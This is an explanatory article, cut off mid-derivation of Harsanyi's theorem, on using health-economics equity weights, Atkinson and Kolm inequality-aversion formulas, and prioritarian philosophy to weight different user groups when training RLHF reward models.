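# Equity weights and prioritarian aggregation for reward models that serve unequal groups

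## Weighing benefits in health economics and averaging preferences in reward models

An equity weight is a number that multiplies a benefit when it goes to someone who is worse off. With a weight of 2 for the poorest fifth of a population, one extra year of healthy life for a person in that fifth counts as much as two for a person in the richest fifth. Health economists have proposed such weights since at least the early 1990s, because a public health service has a limited budget and each treatment it buys helps some people and not others.

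Developers of AI language models face a similar decision. They collect many people's judgments about which answers are better, combine them into one score, and train the model to produce answers that score highly. People disagree about what a good answer is, and some benefit far more from the finished model than others. Using equity weights from health economics to build the score is a proposal rather than an established practice, though researchers have trained models on several related formulas.

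### How a reward model turns choices into a score

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then train it on a small set of good example answers. Neither step provides much information about which of two fluent answers people prefer. Developers get that information through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with people comparing answers. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that a person cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph but can reliably say which of two is better.

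Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a function r that gives every response a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a wider gap moves it towards 0% or 100%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

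The developer then freezes the reward model and trains the language model to raise its score, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without the penalty, training tends to produce degenerate text that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Rawat notes that it has the same aggregation problem.

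Suppose one hundred annotators compare A with B and seventy prefer A. The fitted score for A is then higher than the score for B by the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the training. If the model began by giving A and B equally often, it gives A 70% of the time at β = 1 and almost 99% of the time at β = 5. Without anyone having to decide it, the thirty annotators who preferred B rarely get that response at β = 5.

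The usual statistical reading treats those thirty as noise around a shared truth, which is reasonable when the question is whether a piece of code runs. Halpern and colleagues argue that when people want different things, fitting the score also combines their preferences, and that under idealised conditions it ranks responses as the Borda count, a voting rule, would. Small technical choices change the rule. For example, many prominent pipelines first reduce each comparison to its majority verdict, which discards the difference between a 51–49 split and a unanimous one.

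Pooled training also gives annotators different weights, though developers rarely describe it that way. The fitting procedure sums errors over comparisons, not people, so an annotator who labels a thousand pairs has ten times the weight of one who labels a hundred. A developer who drops annotators for giving too many unexpected answers sets their weight to zero. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists such decisions that every pipeline requires: whom to recruit, what to ask them, how to check their answers, and whether to preserve disagreement or average it out. Existing pipelines handle these very differently, and the technical reports often give only partial reasons or none.

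### What a QALY counts, and for whom

Health economists have their own single score, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). It is a year of life multiplied by a rating of health during that year, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Ten years at a quality of 0.7 make seven QALYs. Officials can use QALYs to compare a hip replacement, which mostly improves quality of life, with a cancer drug, which mostly lengthens life.

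Standard cost-effectiveness analysis adds up QALYs without regard to who receives them. Cookson, Mirelman and colleagues (2017), in *Using Cost-Effectiveness Analysis to Address Health Equity Concerns*, describe this as a value judgment with the slogan "a QALY is a QALY". It is egalitarian in that everyone's health counts equally. But it also ranks a programme that adds 1,000 QALYs among people who can already expect 75 healthy years above one that adds 999 among people who can expect 60.

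The total has to be a net figure, because money spent on one programme can't be spent on another. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Asaria, Griffin and Cookson, 2015) uses the example of bowel cancer screening in England, which costs £72 million over the lifetimes of a million people. If the health service can buy a QALY elsewhere for £20,000, that money would have bought other patients 3,600 QALYs, so the programme is worth running only if it produces more than that.

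Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) keeps this accounting and splits it by social group. The analyst estimates how much healthy life each group can expect now, models what the programme adds for each group and what its cost takes away, decides which differences between groups are unfair, and only then compares the options. In the screening case the health service posts test kits to people aged 60 to 74. Among men in areas with fewer residents of South Asian origin, 66% in the least deprived fifth returned the kit, against 42% in the most deprived fifth. Asaria and colleagues compared two remedies:

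- a basic reminder letter to everyone, at £3.50 each, which they assumed would raise uptake by 6 percentage points;
- a fuller letter at £7, sent only to deprived areas and those with the highest share of South Asian residents, which they assumed would raise uptake there by 12 points.

The universal letter produced 1,000 more QALYs than the targeted letter, so an ordinary analysis would have favored it. But the targeted letter did more for the most deprived groups and left health more equal on every index Asaria and colleagues calculated. When they scored both options with a formula that gives priority to the less healthy, the targeted letter scored higher once the formula's inequality aversion parameter exceeded 8.

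In the screening study, if the analyst judges health differences due to deprivation to be fair, the universal letter ranks first at every level of inequality aversion tested. If the cost of screening falls entirely on the least healthy group, giving very strong priority to the worst off means choosing no screening at all, because that group loses more than it gains. The result depends on who loses as much as on who gains, and the same would be true of a language model wherever better answers for one group come at the expense of another's.

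### Two kinds of equity weight

The opening example uses a fixed group weight. Everyone in the poorest fifth gets a weight of 2, however healthy that fifth is or becomes. A level-dependent weight instead reflects how badly off a person currently is and shrinks as that person becomes better off.

Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, put both into one expression. The weight on a small health gain for person i, relative to the same gain for person j, is

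(ωᵢ / ωⱼ) × (hⱼ / hᵢ)^ε.

Here ω is a weight attached to a person's place in the income ranking, h is the healthy life that person can expect, and ε is inequality aversion, the parameter from the screening example. Suppose two groups expect 62 and 74 healthy years and have equal income weights. At ε = 5.36, the median answer in the Dutch survey, a gain to the worse-off group counts 2.6 times as much as the same gain to the other group. If the worse-off group's expectation rises to 70 years, the same ε gives a weight of about 1.35, and at 74 years the weight is 1. A fixed weight of 2.6 would not change as the gap closed, and would still favor that group if it overtook the other.

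Robson and colleagues designed the survey to separate the two. Each participant chose between health programmes for two anonymous groups, then made the same choices, with the same health figures, for groups labelled "Richest Fifth" and "Poorest Fifth". The researchers attribute any change in the answers to the income label, and so to a fixed weight.

Inequality aversion and fixed group weights are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Cookson and colleagues explain that a given level of inequality aversion, combined with the current distribution of health, implies a specific weight for a group such as residents of deprived areas. In a published table, that weight looks the same as a fixed weight for the group. The difference shows only when the distribution of health changes and someone has to decide whether to recalculate the weight.

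The closest parallel in AI alignment is *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Human labels are expensive, so developers let an AI system guess many people's preferences and buy real labels for only some of the comparisons. The guesses are more accurate for some people than for others. Ding and colleagues measure how accurately the training data represent each person and spend the label budget where it raises a welfare score most. The value of one more label is roughly the expected gain in accuracy, times a fixed weight for that person, times a factor that grows as the person's current accuracy falls. For example, a tutoring application might give a higher fixed weight to learners who like to be led by questions. These learners need not be disadvantaged, and Ding and colleagues state explicitly that the fixed weight and the accuracy factor can favor different people.

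Ding and colleagues also prove that once the priority for poorly represented people is steep enough, the best allocation (if there is only one) maximises the level of the worst-represented person, and the fixed weights no longer affect it. The same effect appeared in the Dutch survey, where the researchers could not work out an income weight for participants who would give up almost any amount of total health to help the worse-off group, because the weight no longer affected those participants' choices.

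This work does not yet produce equity-weighted rewards. The researchers chose the weights themselves and used them to decide whose preferences get a human label, not to calculate the reward.

### Three meanings of "worse off"

Health economists disagree about who the worse off are. In the lecture *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, Cookson (2024) asks whether it is fairer to fund a new drug for late-stage skin cancer or screening for depression in mothers. Concern for severity favours the drug because the cancer patients are close to death, but concern for social inequality favours the screening. Most deaths from skin cancer occur after 70 among people with above-average lifetime health and wealth, while the babies of depressed mothers can expect less than average of both.

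With reward models the phrase has at least three meanings, and arguments slide between them easily.

One kind of disadvantage is in a person's life, such as poverty, illness or little schooling. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) usually tracks this kind, which has nothing to do with AI as such.

A person can also be badly served by the model. In *From Efficiency to Equity*, Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025) measure this by computing how often a preference model mispredicts each user's choices. They then apply economists' indices of income inequality to the spread of those errors across users. The method requires a record of who made each choice, which several widely used preference datasets lack.

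The last sense of being worse off is holding minority preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists "minority erasure" among the expected failures of RLHF, where averaging smooths away rare but important preferences. The thirty annotators above are worse off in this sense regardless of their income.

Suppose most users of an assistant are fluent in English, and a smaller group writes in English as a second language and gets poorer answers because the model misreads their phrasing.

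| User | Disadvantaged in life | Badly served | Minority preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon writing in her second language, who wants the short, direct answers most users want | No | Yes | No |
| An unemployed native speaker with a chronic illness, who wants the same short answers and gets good ones | Yes | No | No |
| A comfortable retired judge, a native speaker, who likes long formal answers and gets them by asking | No | No | Yes |

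The categories overlap in real populations. Many second-language speakers are also poor, and training on pooled labels can give people with minority preferences bad answers. But the categories need different remedies. Counting the surgeon's votes double would not help her, because she and the majority already agree on which answers are better, and reweighting people who agree cannot change the ranking. She needs more training effort on prompts phrased like hers. A weight based on how well the model serves each group could direct effort there, but a weight based on income would direct it to the unemployed man, whose answers are already good.

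### Related attempts and open questions

Several research groups have used welfare formulas of this kind in AI training. *Balancing Act* (2024) chooses among candidate reward functions by the sum, product or minimum of their scores on competing objectives, and treats all three as settings of one formula. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) reshapes scores so that improvements at the low end count for more, because a plain sum can hide one disastrous score behind many slightly good ones. It applies this weighting across qualities of an answer rather than across people. *APPA* (2026) deals with groups of people, adjusting how their rewards combine during training and reporting the lowest group score alongside the average. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez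 and colleagues (2026) present a general framework in which a designer can give each person a weight, cap the harm to any individual or group, or protect the worst-off person first.

In this work, the researchers choose the formula and its settings. Under the health-economic proposal, surveys of the public would determine the settings, and officials or a company would be accountable for them.

Whether equity weights can work in a reward model depends first on how they would change the training target. A weight that depends on how well off a person is requires a measure whose levels mean the same thing for different people. Economists designed the QALY to be comparable in this way, but a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero and comes from choices that reveal only differences.

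Researchers can elicit equity weights for health by asking survey participants how many years of healthy life they would trade for a more equal distribution. It is much less obvious what participants would be trading if the benefit were a better answer from a chatbot, or whether weights elicited for health are valid outside it.

The last question is how an AI developer could publicly defend its choice of weights. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) explains that in welfare economics the weights are set by a "social planner", a real or imagined body that represents society's preferences. An AI developer does not have that role by default. Even NICE, the public body that decides which treatments the health service in England should fund, had by 2024 excluded weights based on inequality aversion from its appraisals of new medicines.

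## The Atkinson and Kolm formulas and what they do to a training target

Suppose a developer has trained three versions of an assistant, called policies X, Y and Z, and can measure how well each one serves two groups of users. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a model's behaviour. Group A makes up 80% of users and group B makes up 20%. The level of service runs from 0, where the assistant is useless to a group, to 1, where it could not serve that group better. The figures are fictional.

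| Policy | Level of A | Level of B | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.820 |
| Y | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.804 |
| Z | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.736 |

A developer who maximises the average chooses X. Under Y, each person in B would gain 0.16 and each person in A would lose 0.06, but A has four times as many people, so the average would fall by 0.016. Z brings the groups almost level, but compared with Y, each person in B gains only another 0.06 while each person in A loses another 0.10. Whether B's gains justify A's losses depends on how much more a benefit to B should count than an equal benefit to A.

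### The Atkinson formula

The economist Anthony Atkinson published his formula for measuring income inequality in 1970. Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969 (Aaberge, 2017).

The calculation starts by converting each person's level h into a value:

v(h) = h^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or ln h when ε = 1.

At ε = 0, the value equals the level h. At higher ε, the curve flattens as h rises, so going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds more value than going from 0.8 to 0.9. Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017), in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*, derive this shape by assuming that society's welfare is a sum of separate values, one per household, and that multiplying every income by the same number never changes which distribution is better.

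The next step is to average the values, counting each group by its share f of the population. The last step is to find the level that would produce the same average value if everyone had it. This is the equally distributed equivalent (EDE):

EDE = (Σ fᵢ hᵢ^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)).

At ε = 1, policy X has an average of 0.82 and an EDE of 0.80. The Atkinson index of inequality is the gap between them as a share of the average, 1 − EDE/average, or about 0.024 here. Someone with this ε would give up about 2.4% of the average benefit if the rest could be shared equally.

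The slope of the value curve, h^(−ε), produces the level-dependent weight in the Dutch survey's formula. For a small gain to a person in B, relative to the same gain to a person in A, the weight is

(h_A / h_B)^ε.

At ε = 1, the weight on B relative to A is the ratio of A's level to B's, so at X a gain to B counts 0.90/0.50 = 1.8 times as much as an equal gain to A.

Economists often explain the weight with Arthur Okun's leaky bucket. Some of the money carried from rich to poor leaks out on the way, and an observer says how much leakage is acceptable. Okun imagined taxing a family earning $45,000 by $4,000 and giving the proceeds to four families earning $5,000 each. He would have tolerated a leak of 60%. Gaspar and colleagues calculate that this answer implies an ε of 0.43. The weight formula, which is exact only for very small transfers, gives 0.42.

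Estimates of ε are much higher for health. *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016) reports a median of 10.95 from an online survey. The poorest fifth of England's population could expect 62 years of healthy life and the richest fifth 74, so the weight on a small gain to the poorest, relative to the same gain to the richest, is (74/62)^10.95, or about 6.9. The ratio of the two levels is only 1.19, so a substantial weight requires a large exponent. The same exponent gives a weight of 624 when applied to the ratio of 1.8 at policy X.

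### Which policy wins

| Inequality aversion ε | EDE of X | EDE of Y | EDE of Z | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.820 | 0.804 | 0.736 | X |
| 0.48 | 0.811 | 0.802 | 0.736 | X |
| 1 | 0.8002 | 0.8004 | 0.7360 | Y |
| 10.95 | 0.587 | 0.752 | 0.735 | Y |
| 20 | 0.544 | 0.717 | 0.735 | Z |
| Maximin | 0.500 | 0.660 | 0.720 | Z |

The value 0.48 also comes from survey answers. Policy X ranks first until ε is just under 1, Y from there until about 14.6, and Z above that. Two people who set ε at 1 and 10.95 would therefore give B very different weights but both choose Y, while someone who set it at 0.48 would choose X.

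Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, warn that small changes in the parameter can produce very different policies. They propose computing a short list of policies that includes one close to the best achievable for every level of inequality aversion. In a healthcare example, three policies were enough to guarantee 60% of the best value at every level. The fictional assistant is an easier case because Y is never more than about 8% below the best of its three options. A developer who can accept that loss can choose Y without settling ε.

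The marginal weight can make very high values of ε seem more extreme than they are. In *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) instead ask how much one person may lose so that another can gain without limit, if the two start out equal. With ε at 1 or below, the person may lose everything. The limit is half at ε = 2 and about 30% at ε = 3. By the same formula, ε = 10.95 gives a strict but not absurd limit of just under 7%.

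This protection is weaker for small groups. Under Fleurbaey and Zambrano's formula, one person facing one other is left with a fraction 2^(1/(1−ε)) of the starting level, and one person facing two others with 3^(1/(1−ε)). By the same pattern, a group that makes up a fifth of the population could lose up to 80% at ε = 2 and 15% at ε = 10.95. For a group of 1%, the limits are 99% and 37%. These are outer bounds, since group A cannot gain without limit on a scale that stops at 1, but a moderate ε still guarantees little protection to a very small minority.

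### The power mean

Machine-learning researchers usually know the Atkinson EDE as the power mean,

M_p = (Σ fᵢ hᵢ^p)^(1/p), with p = 1 − ε.

At p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average. At p = 0 it is the geometric mean, which ranks policies by the product of people's levels and is also called Nash welfare. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the level of the worst-off group, which is maximin. Some papers use other letters. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), on when an AI tool should ask the user for clarification, writes γ for ε, and *GTAlign* (2025) writes ρ for p. The two parties in *GTAlign* are a user and the language model, and the reward is the square root of the product of their welfare scores.

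Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, gives the strongest formal case for this family. He lists conditions that a measure of overall welfare should meet:

- Raising someone's level raises the total.
- Swapping people's names, along with their population weights, changes nothing.
- The ranking has no sudden jumps.
- If two policies treat a group identically, that group's level does not affect which policy is better.
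- Multiplying every level by the same number multiplies the result by that number.
- If everyone is at level 1, the result is 1.

Only power means meet all of these conditions. If welfare must also never fall when the same total is spread more evenly, p can be at most 1. Cousins concludes that the power mean is "effectively the only reasonable family", but this conclusion depends on accepting every condition. The Kolm formula fails the multiplication condition, and a formula that weights people by rank fails the one about unaffected groups, yet both are respectable choices in health economics.

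### What changes in training

An equity-weighted version of RLHF would replace the average reward with the EDE of the groups' levels and keep the drift penalty. Each training step would then combine the groups' interests, weighting group i's in proportion to fᵢ × hᵢ^(−ε).

With ε = 10.95 and the model at X, group B makes up 20% of users but has more than 99% of the influence on training. Its share of the influence falls to 78% at Y and about 25% at Z. Training would therefore focus almost entirely on B at first and move close to ordinary averaging as the gap closed.

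A developer can't set these weights in a reward model just once. A reward model scores one answer at a time, but B's weight depends on how well the assistant serves B across all its conversations, which changes during training. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that, for sequences of actions, a curved welfare function of expected totals does not split into a reward for each step. The developer would have to know which group each conversation belongs to and keep re-estimating how well the assistant serves each group.

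The ranking of two assistants can also depend on whether the developer averages over prompts before or after applying the formula. Suppose one assistant answers half of all prompts in a style that suits A (A gets 0.9, B gets 0.3) and half in a style that suits B (A gets 0.3, B gets 0.9), so both groups average 0.60. A second assistant gives both groups 0.56 on every prompt. The first assistant scores higher if the developer averages first, 0.60 to 0.56, but lower if the developer applies the formula to each prompt at ε = 1 and then averages, 0.55 to 0.56.

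*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues that only averaging before applying the formula properly guarantees fair treatment, while *When to Ask a Question* evaluates welfare on realised outcomes. According to Kim and colleagues, averaging first suits policies that run many times with rewards that accumulate, and applying the formula first suits cases where a single run matters. An assistant that people use every day seems to fit the first case, except for someone who asks it a single urgent medical question.

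A steep weight also magnifies measurement error. If the true level of B at X is 0.50 but the developer's estimate could range from 0.45 to 0.55, B's weight at ε = 10.95 could range from 1,978 down to 220. Cousins shows that the problem arises even under Nash welfare. Suppose members of one group always get 1, while members of another get 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. Nash welfare for two equal groups is then 0.1. But about 37% of the time, 100 observations of the second group will all be 0, and so will the estimate of Nash welfare. If the groups can have unequal weights, no fixed number of observations is enough for every case.

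Cousins prefers to minimise a power mean of each group's losses, with p of at least 1, because sampling error affects it much less. This changes the target. The levels at X, 0.90 and 0.50, become losses of 0.10 and 0.50 when measured as shortfalls from a perfect 1, so the ratio between the groups is 5 instead of 1.8.

### Where the scale starts

The change from levels to losses illustrates a general weakness of the Atkinson weight. The weight depends on the ratio of two levels, and a ratio is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. Asaria and colleagues therefore require a health measure that has one, such as healthy life expectancy, where zero means no healthy life at all. Bradley–Terry scores have no true zero, so their ratios are not meaningful.

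If the developer adds the same constant to every level in the example and keeps ε at 10.95, no user becomes better or worse off.

| Constant added to every level | B's weight at X | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | about 45 million | Z |
| 0 | 624 | Y |
| +1 | 13 | Y |
| +10 | 1.5 | X |

After adding 10, the levels at X are 10.9 and 10.5, a ratio of 1.04. The EDE of X is then 10.806 and that of Y is 10.801, so X again ranks higher, as it did with no inequality aversion. Cousins proves that as the constant grows, every power mean with a finite p approaches plain averaging. A developer could therefore publish a high ε as a commitment to the worst off and cancel its effect by adding a large constant to the levels.

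In the other direction, subtracting 0.5 brings B's level at X to 0, which makes the EDE 0 for any ε of 1 or more, however well the assistant serves A. Subtracting more makes the level negative, and the formula no longer makes sense. *GTAlign* treats the collapse at zero as an advantage, because training then can't raise the total while leaving one side with nothing. That argument is reasonable if a level of zero really means that a side gets nothing. Kim and colleagues assume that all rewards are positive. The number of policies their method may need grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest possible reward, so it also depends on where zero is set.

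### The Kolm formula

The Kolm formula uses differences where the Atkinson formula uses ratios. Its value curve is −e^(−αh), where α is the inequality aversion parameter. Averaging the values and converting back to a level gives

EDE = −(1/α) × ln(Σ fᵢ e^(−αhᵢ)),

and the weight on a small gain to B relative to A is e^(α(h_A − h_B)).

Under the Kolm formula, adding 10 to every level doesn't change the gap between the groups, so the weight stays the same. Every EDE rises by exactly 10, so the ranking stays the same too. Economists call this an absolute view of inequality, because equal additions leave inequality unchanged. The Atkinson formula reflects a relative view, in which equal percentage changes leave inequality unchanged. *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* also labels the absolute view "leftist" and the relative view "rightist", and notes that Kolm proposed "centrist"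 measures in between.

The weights in Kolm's formula change with the unit of measurement unless α is adjusted to match. The English survey's median α was 0.15 per year of healthy life, which gives a weight of about 6 at a gap of 12 years. On the assistant's scale from 0 to 1, the gap at X is 0.40, so the same α gives a weight of 1.06, and X wins. If the developer reports the levels as percentages, the gap is 40, the weight is about 403, and Y wins. To keep the weights the same after switching to percentages, the developer has to divide α by 100. On the scale from 0 to 1, Y overtakes X at an α of about 1.4, and Z overtakes Y at about 20. The Atkinson formula needs no such adjustment, because multiplying every level by 100 leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

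Both formulas can fit the same opinions. From one set of answers, Robson and colleagues obtained a weight of 6.95 with the Atkinson formula and 6.20 with Kolm's, and the targeted letter in the bowel cancer screening study was the preferred option under both. The weights diverge when health levels change a lot. If each English group gained 20 healthy years, the Atkinson weight would fall to about 4.5, while the Kolm weight would stay at 6.20.

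Kolm's formula seems better suited to reward scores because it doesn't require choosing a zero point, but it works only if both groups' scores share one scale. If the developer fits a separate reward model to each group, each model has its own arbitrary constant. Adding 0.4 to B's scores alone would make X look perfectly equal, and B would lose its extra weight under either formula. Only an average, with or without fixed group weights, ranks the policies the same way whatever the constants are, because it doesn't depend on which group is worse off.

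In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) reject the relative view for a different reason. They start from medical triage, where hospitals normally give priority to the sickest but in a disaster give it to those most likely to survive. The Atkinson formula can't express this change, because scaling every level down by the same factor leaves its ranking unchanged. In a simple version of their alternative, welfare equals the average divided by (1 + average − lowest level). Applied to the assistant, this formula ranks Z first, but it ranks X first if every level is cut to a tenth. They also describe the opposite pattern, in which priority for the worst off grows as overall welfare falls. The mathematics doesn't settle which pattern is right for a language model.

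### Adding a fixed group weight

The weights so far depend only on levels. Suppose the developer instead sets ε to 0 and multiplies every benefit to B by a fixed weight. Y beats X once that weight exceeds 1.5, and Z beats Y once it exceeds about 6.7. With a weight of 7, the developer chooses Z, as under maximin.

The difference appears with a fourth policy, W, which gives A 0.70 and B 0.80. Compared with Z, W has a lower average and a larger gap, and its worse-off group is worse off than either group under Z. The Atkinson formula ranks W below Z at every ε from 0 up. The fixed weight of 7 ranks W first and still rewards transfers from A to B, even though B is now ahead.

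| How a gain to B counts, relative to A | At X | At Y | At Z | At W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 7, ε = 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| No fixed weight, ε = 1 | 1.8 | 1.27 | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| No fixed weight, ε = 10.95 | 624 | 14 | 1.35 | 0.23 |
| Fixed weight of 2, ε = 1 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.75 |
| Rank-based weight | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.17 |

The fourth row multiplies the two kinds together. B's weight still shrinks as it catches up, but at W it has fallen only to 1.75, so B keeps its priority after overtaking A. The developer may intend this, for instance as compensation for past neglect, but no amount of inequality aversion would justify it.

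A fixed group weight also differs from the population share f, although both multiply the group's term in the formula. Cousins admits that weights can look contrary to fairness, but defends population shares by arguing that splitting a group into two subgroups with the same level should not change the result. A fixed weight of 7 goes further, giving a fifth of the users about 64% of the total weight.

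The last row uses a version of the Gini index, in which a person's weight depends only on their rank from worst off to best off. The *Equity-Adjusted Net Health Benefit Tool*, an online calculator based on the Dutch survey of health inequality aversion, includes this formula and the other two. With the median answers from the Dutch survey, the Gini formula gives the poorest fifth a weight of 2.67 relative to the richest, compared with 2.58 under the Atkinson formula.

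The rank-based formula is attractive for a reward model because, unlike Atkinson's and Kolm's, it ranks policies the same way after both a common shift and a change of unit. But it ignores the size of the gap. B counts 2.25 times as much whether it trails A by 0.40 or by 0.02, and its weight drops to 0.17 as soon as it moves ahead.

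## Philosophical arguments for and against priority to the worse off

An Atkinson or Kolm formula ranks policies according to a chosen degree of priority to the worse off, but it does not justify giving them priority. Philosophers have debated for decades whether to do so, and much of the dispute concerns risk. Risk matters for training because a developer chooses between policies without knowing exactly how each will affect each user.

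### Priority and equality

In a 1991 lecture, the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed an example from Thomas Nagel. A parent with one healthy child and one sick child must choose between living in a city, where the sick child could get treatment, and a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit gave the healthy and sick children well-being of 20 and 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. Utilitarians rank outcomes by total well-being, so they would choose the suburb, where the total is 34 rather than 30. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the sick child, even though the benefit is smaller. Parfit suggested explaining this with what he called the Priority View, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are.

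The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines the view by a score,

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N),

where w is a person's lifetime well-being and g is a curve that always rises but flattens as it rises. The Atkinson and Kolm value curves are two choices of g. Prioritarians who choose different curves can disagree about Nagel's case. The square root still favours the suburb, 8.00 to 7.63, and with Atkinson's curve the city wins only once ε exceeds about 1.9.

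Three conditions separate prioritarianism from its rivals:

- Moving a fixed amount of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one, so that the gap shrinks, is an improvement (the Pigou–Dalton condition).
- People whom a choice does not affect have no influence on which option is better (separability).
- If one outcome is better than another, it stays better after a small enough change in people's levels (continuity).

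Utilitarianism fails the Pigou–Dalton condition because it ranks outcomes by total well-being, which doesn't change when a transfer gives a worse-off person as much as it takes from a better-off one. The legal scholar Matthew Adler defends the condition by comparing people's claims. Suppose a transfer takes as much well-being from Iris as it gives to Juan, who is worse off. Since the loss and the gain are equal, Juan has the stronger claim if a person's level of well-being affects the strength of their claim at all. A utilitarian has to deny that a person's level of well-being has this effect.

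Leximin, a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next worst off, fails continuity. In the encyclopedia's example, Darsh and a group of others have the same serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets headaches. One pill can either stop his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone else. Leximin gives Darsh the pill no matter how large the group is. This is a good reason to hesitate before training a model on the lowest group score alone.

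The rank-based Gini formula fails separability, because its ranking of two options can depend on the level of someone the choice doesn't affect. Suppose Able and Baker have 50 and 100 under one option and 54 and 90 under another, and Rick has the same level under both. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 from worst off to best off, the second option scores higher than the first if Rick is at 70 (392 to 390), but lower if he is at 10 (228 to 230). Prioritarians find this odd, particularly if Rick lived in ancient Egypt, but the egalitarian philosopher Larry Temkin doesn't. He imagines space travellers who can steer a mineral-rich asteroid towards a planet at some sacrifice to themselves. He thinks they should sacrifice more if everyone else in the universe is better off than the planet's inhabitants, and less if everyone else is worse off, even when the inhabitants' own level is the same in both cases.

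Parfit answered with an analogy to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, but not because other people are lower down. Likewise, prioritarians care about how low a person's well-being is, regardless of how well off others are.

The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is really an alternative to utilitarianism. If g(w), the priority-weighted value of well-being w, is relabeled "well-being", any prioritarian score becomes a plain sum and the ranking doesn't change. The usual reply is that well-being needs a measure chosen independently of the moral ranking. That reply is harder to make for a reward model. Without an independent measure of how much an answer benefits someone, a developer who gives priority to low scores can't be distinguished from one who thinks the top of the scale overstates the benefit.

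### The levelling-down objection

Many egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) tests this view by imagining a population in which some people see well and others are partly blind. If everyone became completely blind, the inequality would disappear, so on this view the change would be in one way good, even though it would be worse for everyone.

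Most egalitarians also value well-being and would say that the well-being lost by blinding everyone far outweighs the gain in equality. Parfit doesn't think this reply is enough, because egalitarians still have to call universal blindness an improvement in one respect. He considers the objection forceful but not decisive. Prioritarians avoid it because their only reason to help the partly blind is that they are badly off, and blinding everyone would not help them or anyone else.

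The fictional assistant gives a milder version. Under policy X, group A is at 0.90 and group B at 0.50. If the developer made the assistant worse for A until A was also at 0.50, the Atkinson index of inequality would fall from 0.024 to 0, which is perfect equality, but the equally distributed equivalent at ε = 1 would fall from 0.80 to 0.50. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning to engineers. Costs of 3 and 3 score better on the Gini index than costs of 1 and 2, although both parties do worse. A developer can avoid this risk by training a model to raise the equally distributed equivalent instead of only to shrink the gap between groups.

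However, the objection can't settle which formula to use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone can rewrite a prioritarian ranking as total well-being minus some index of inequality. An egalitarian and a prioritarian could therefore train a model on the same target and disagree only about the justification for it.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that egalitarians can resist the objection. He thinks its appeal comes from the principle that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone, which he rejects. Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a child whose life is barely worth living, or wait and have a different, happy child. Waiting seems better, yet the first child would not have been better off if she had waited. Parfit replies that his objection doesn't need such a general principle. One can accept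 that some outcomes are better without being better for anyone, as when people keep their promises, and still see nothing good in everyone being blind.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known formal argument for utilitarianism, and against priority, is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three premises:

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility. Every outcome has a utility for that person, and a gamble is worth the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
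2. Society also ranks gambles by the expected value of some score V.
3. If two gambles are equally good for everyone, society is indifferent between them. If one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, society prefers it. This is the ex ante Pareto condition, "ex ante" meaning before anyone knows the result.

By the third premise, society's score for a gamble can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. Now toss a fair coin to decide between two gambles. By the first premise, each person's expected utility for the combination is halfway between the utilities of the two gambles. By the second, society's score is halfway between its two scores. The same holds for a coin with any other bias. Only a function with no curvature behaves like this, so

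V = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + a_N u_N,

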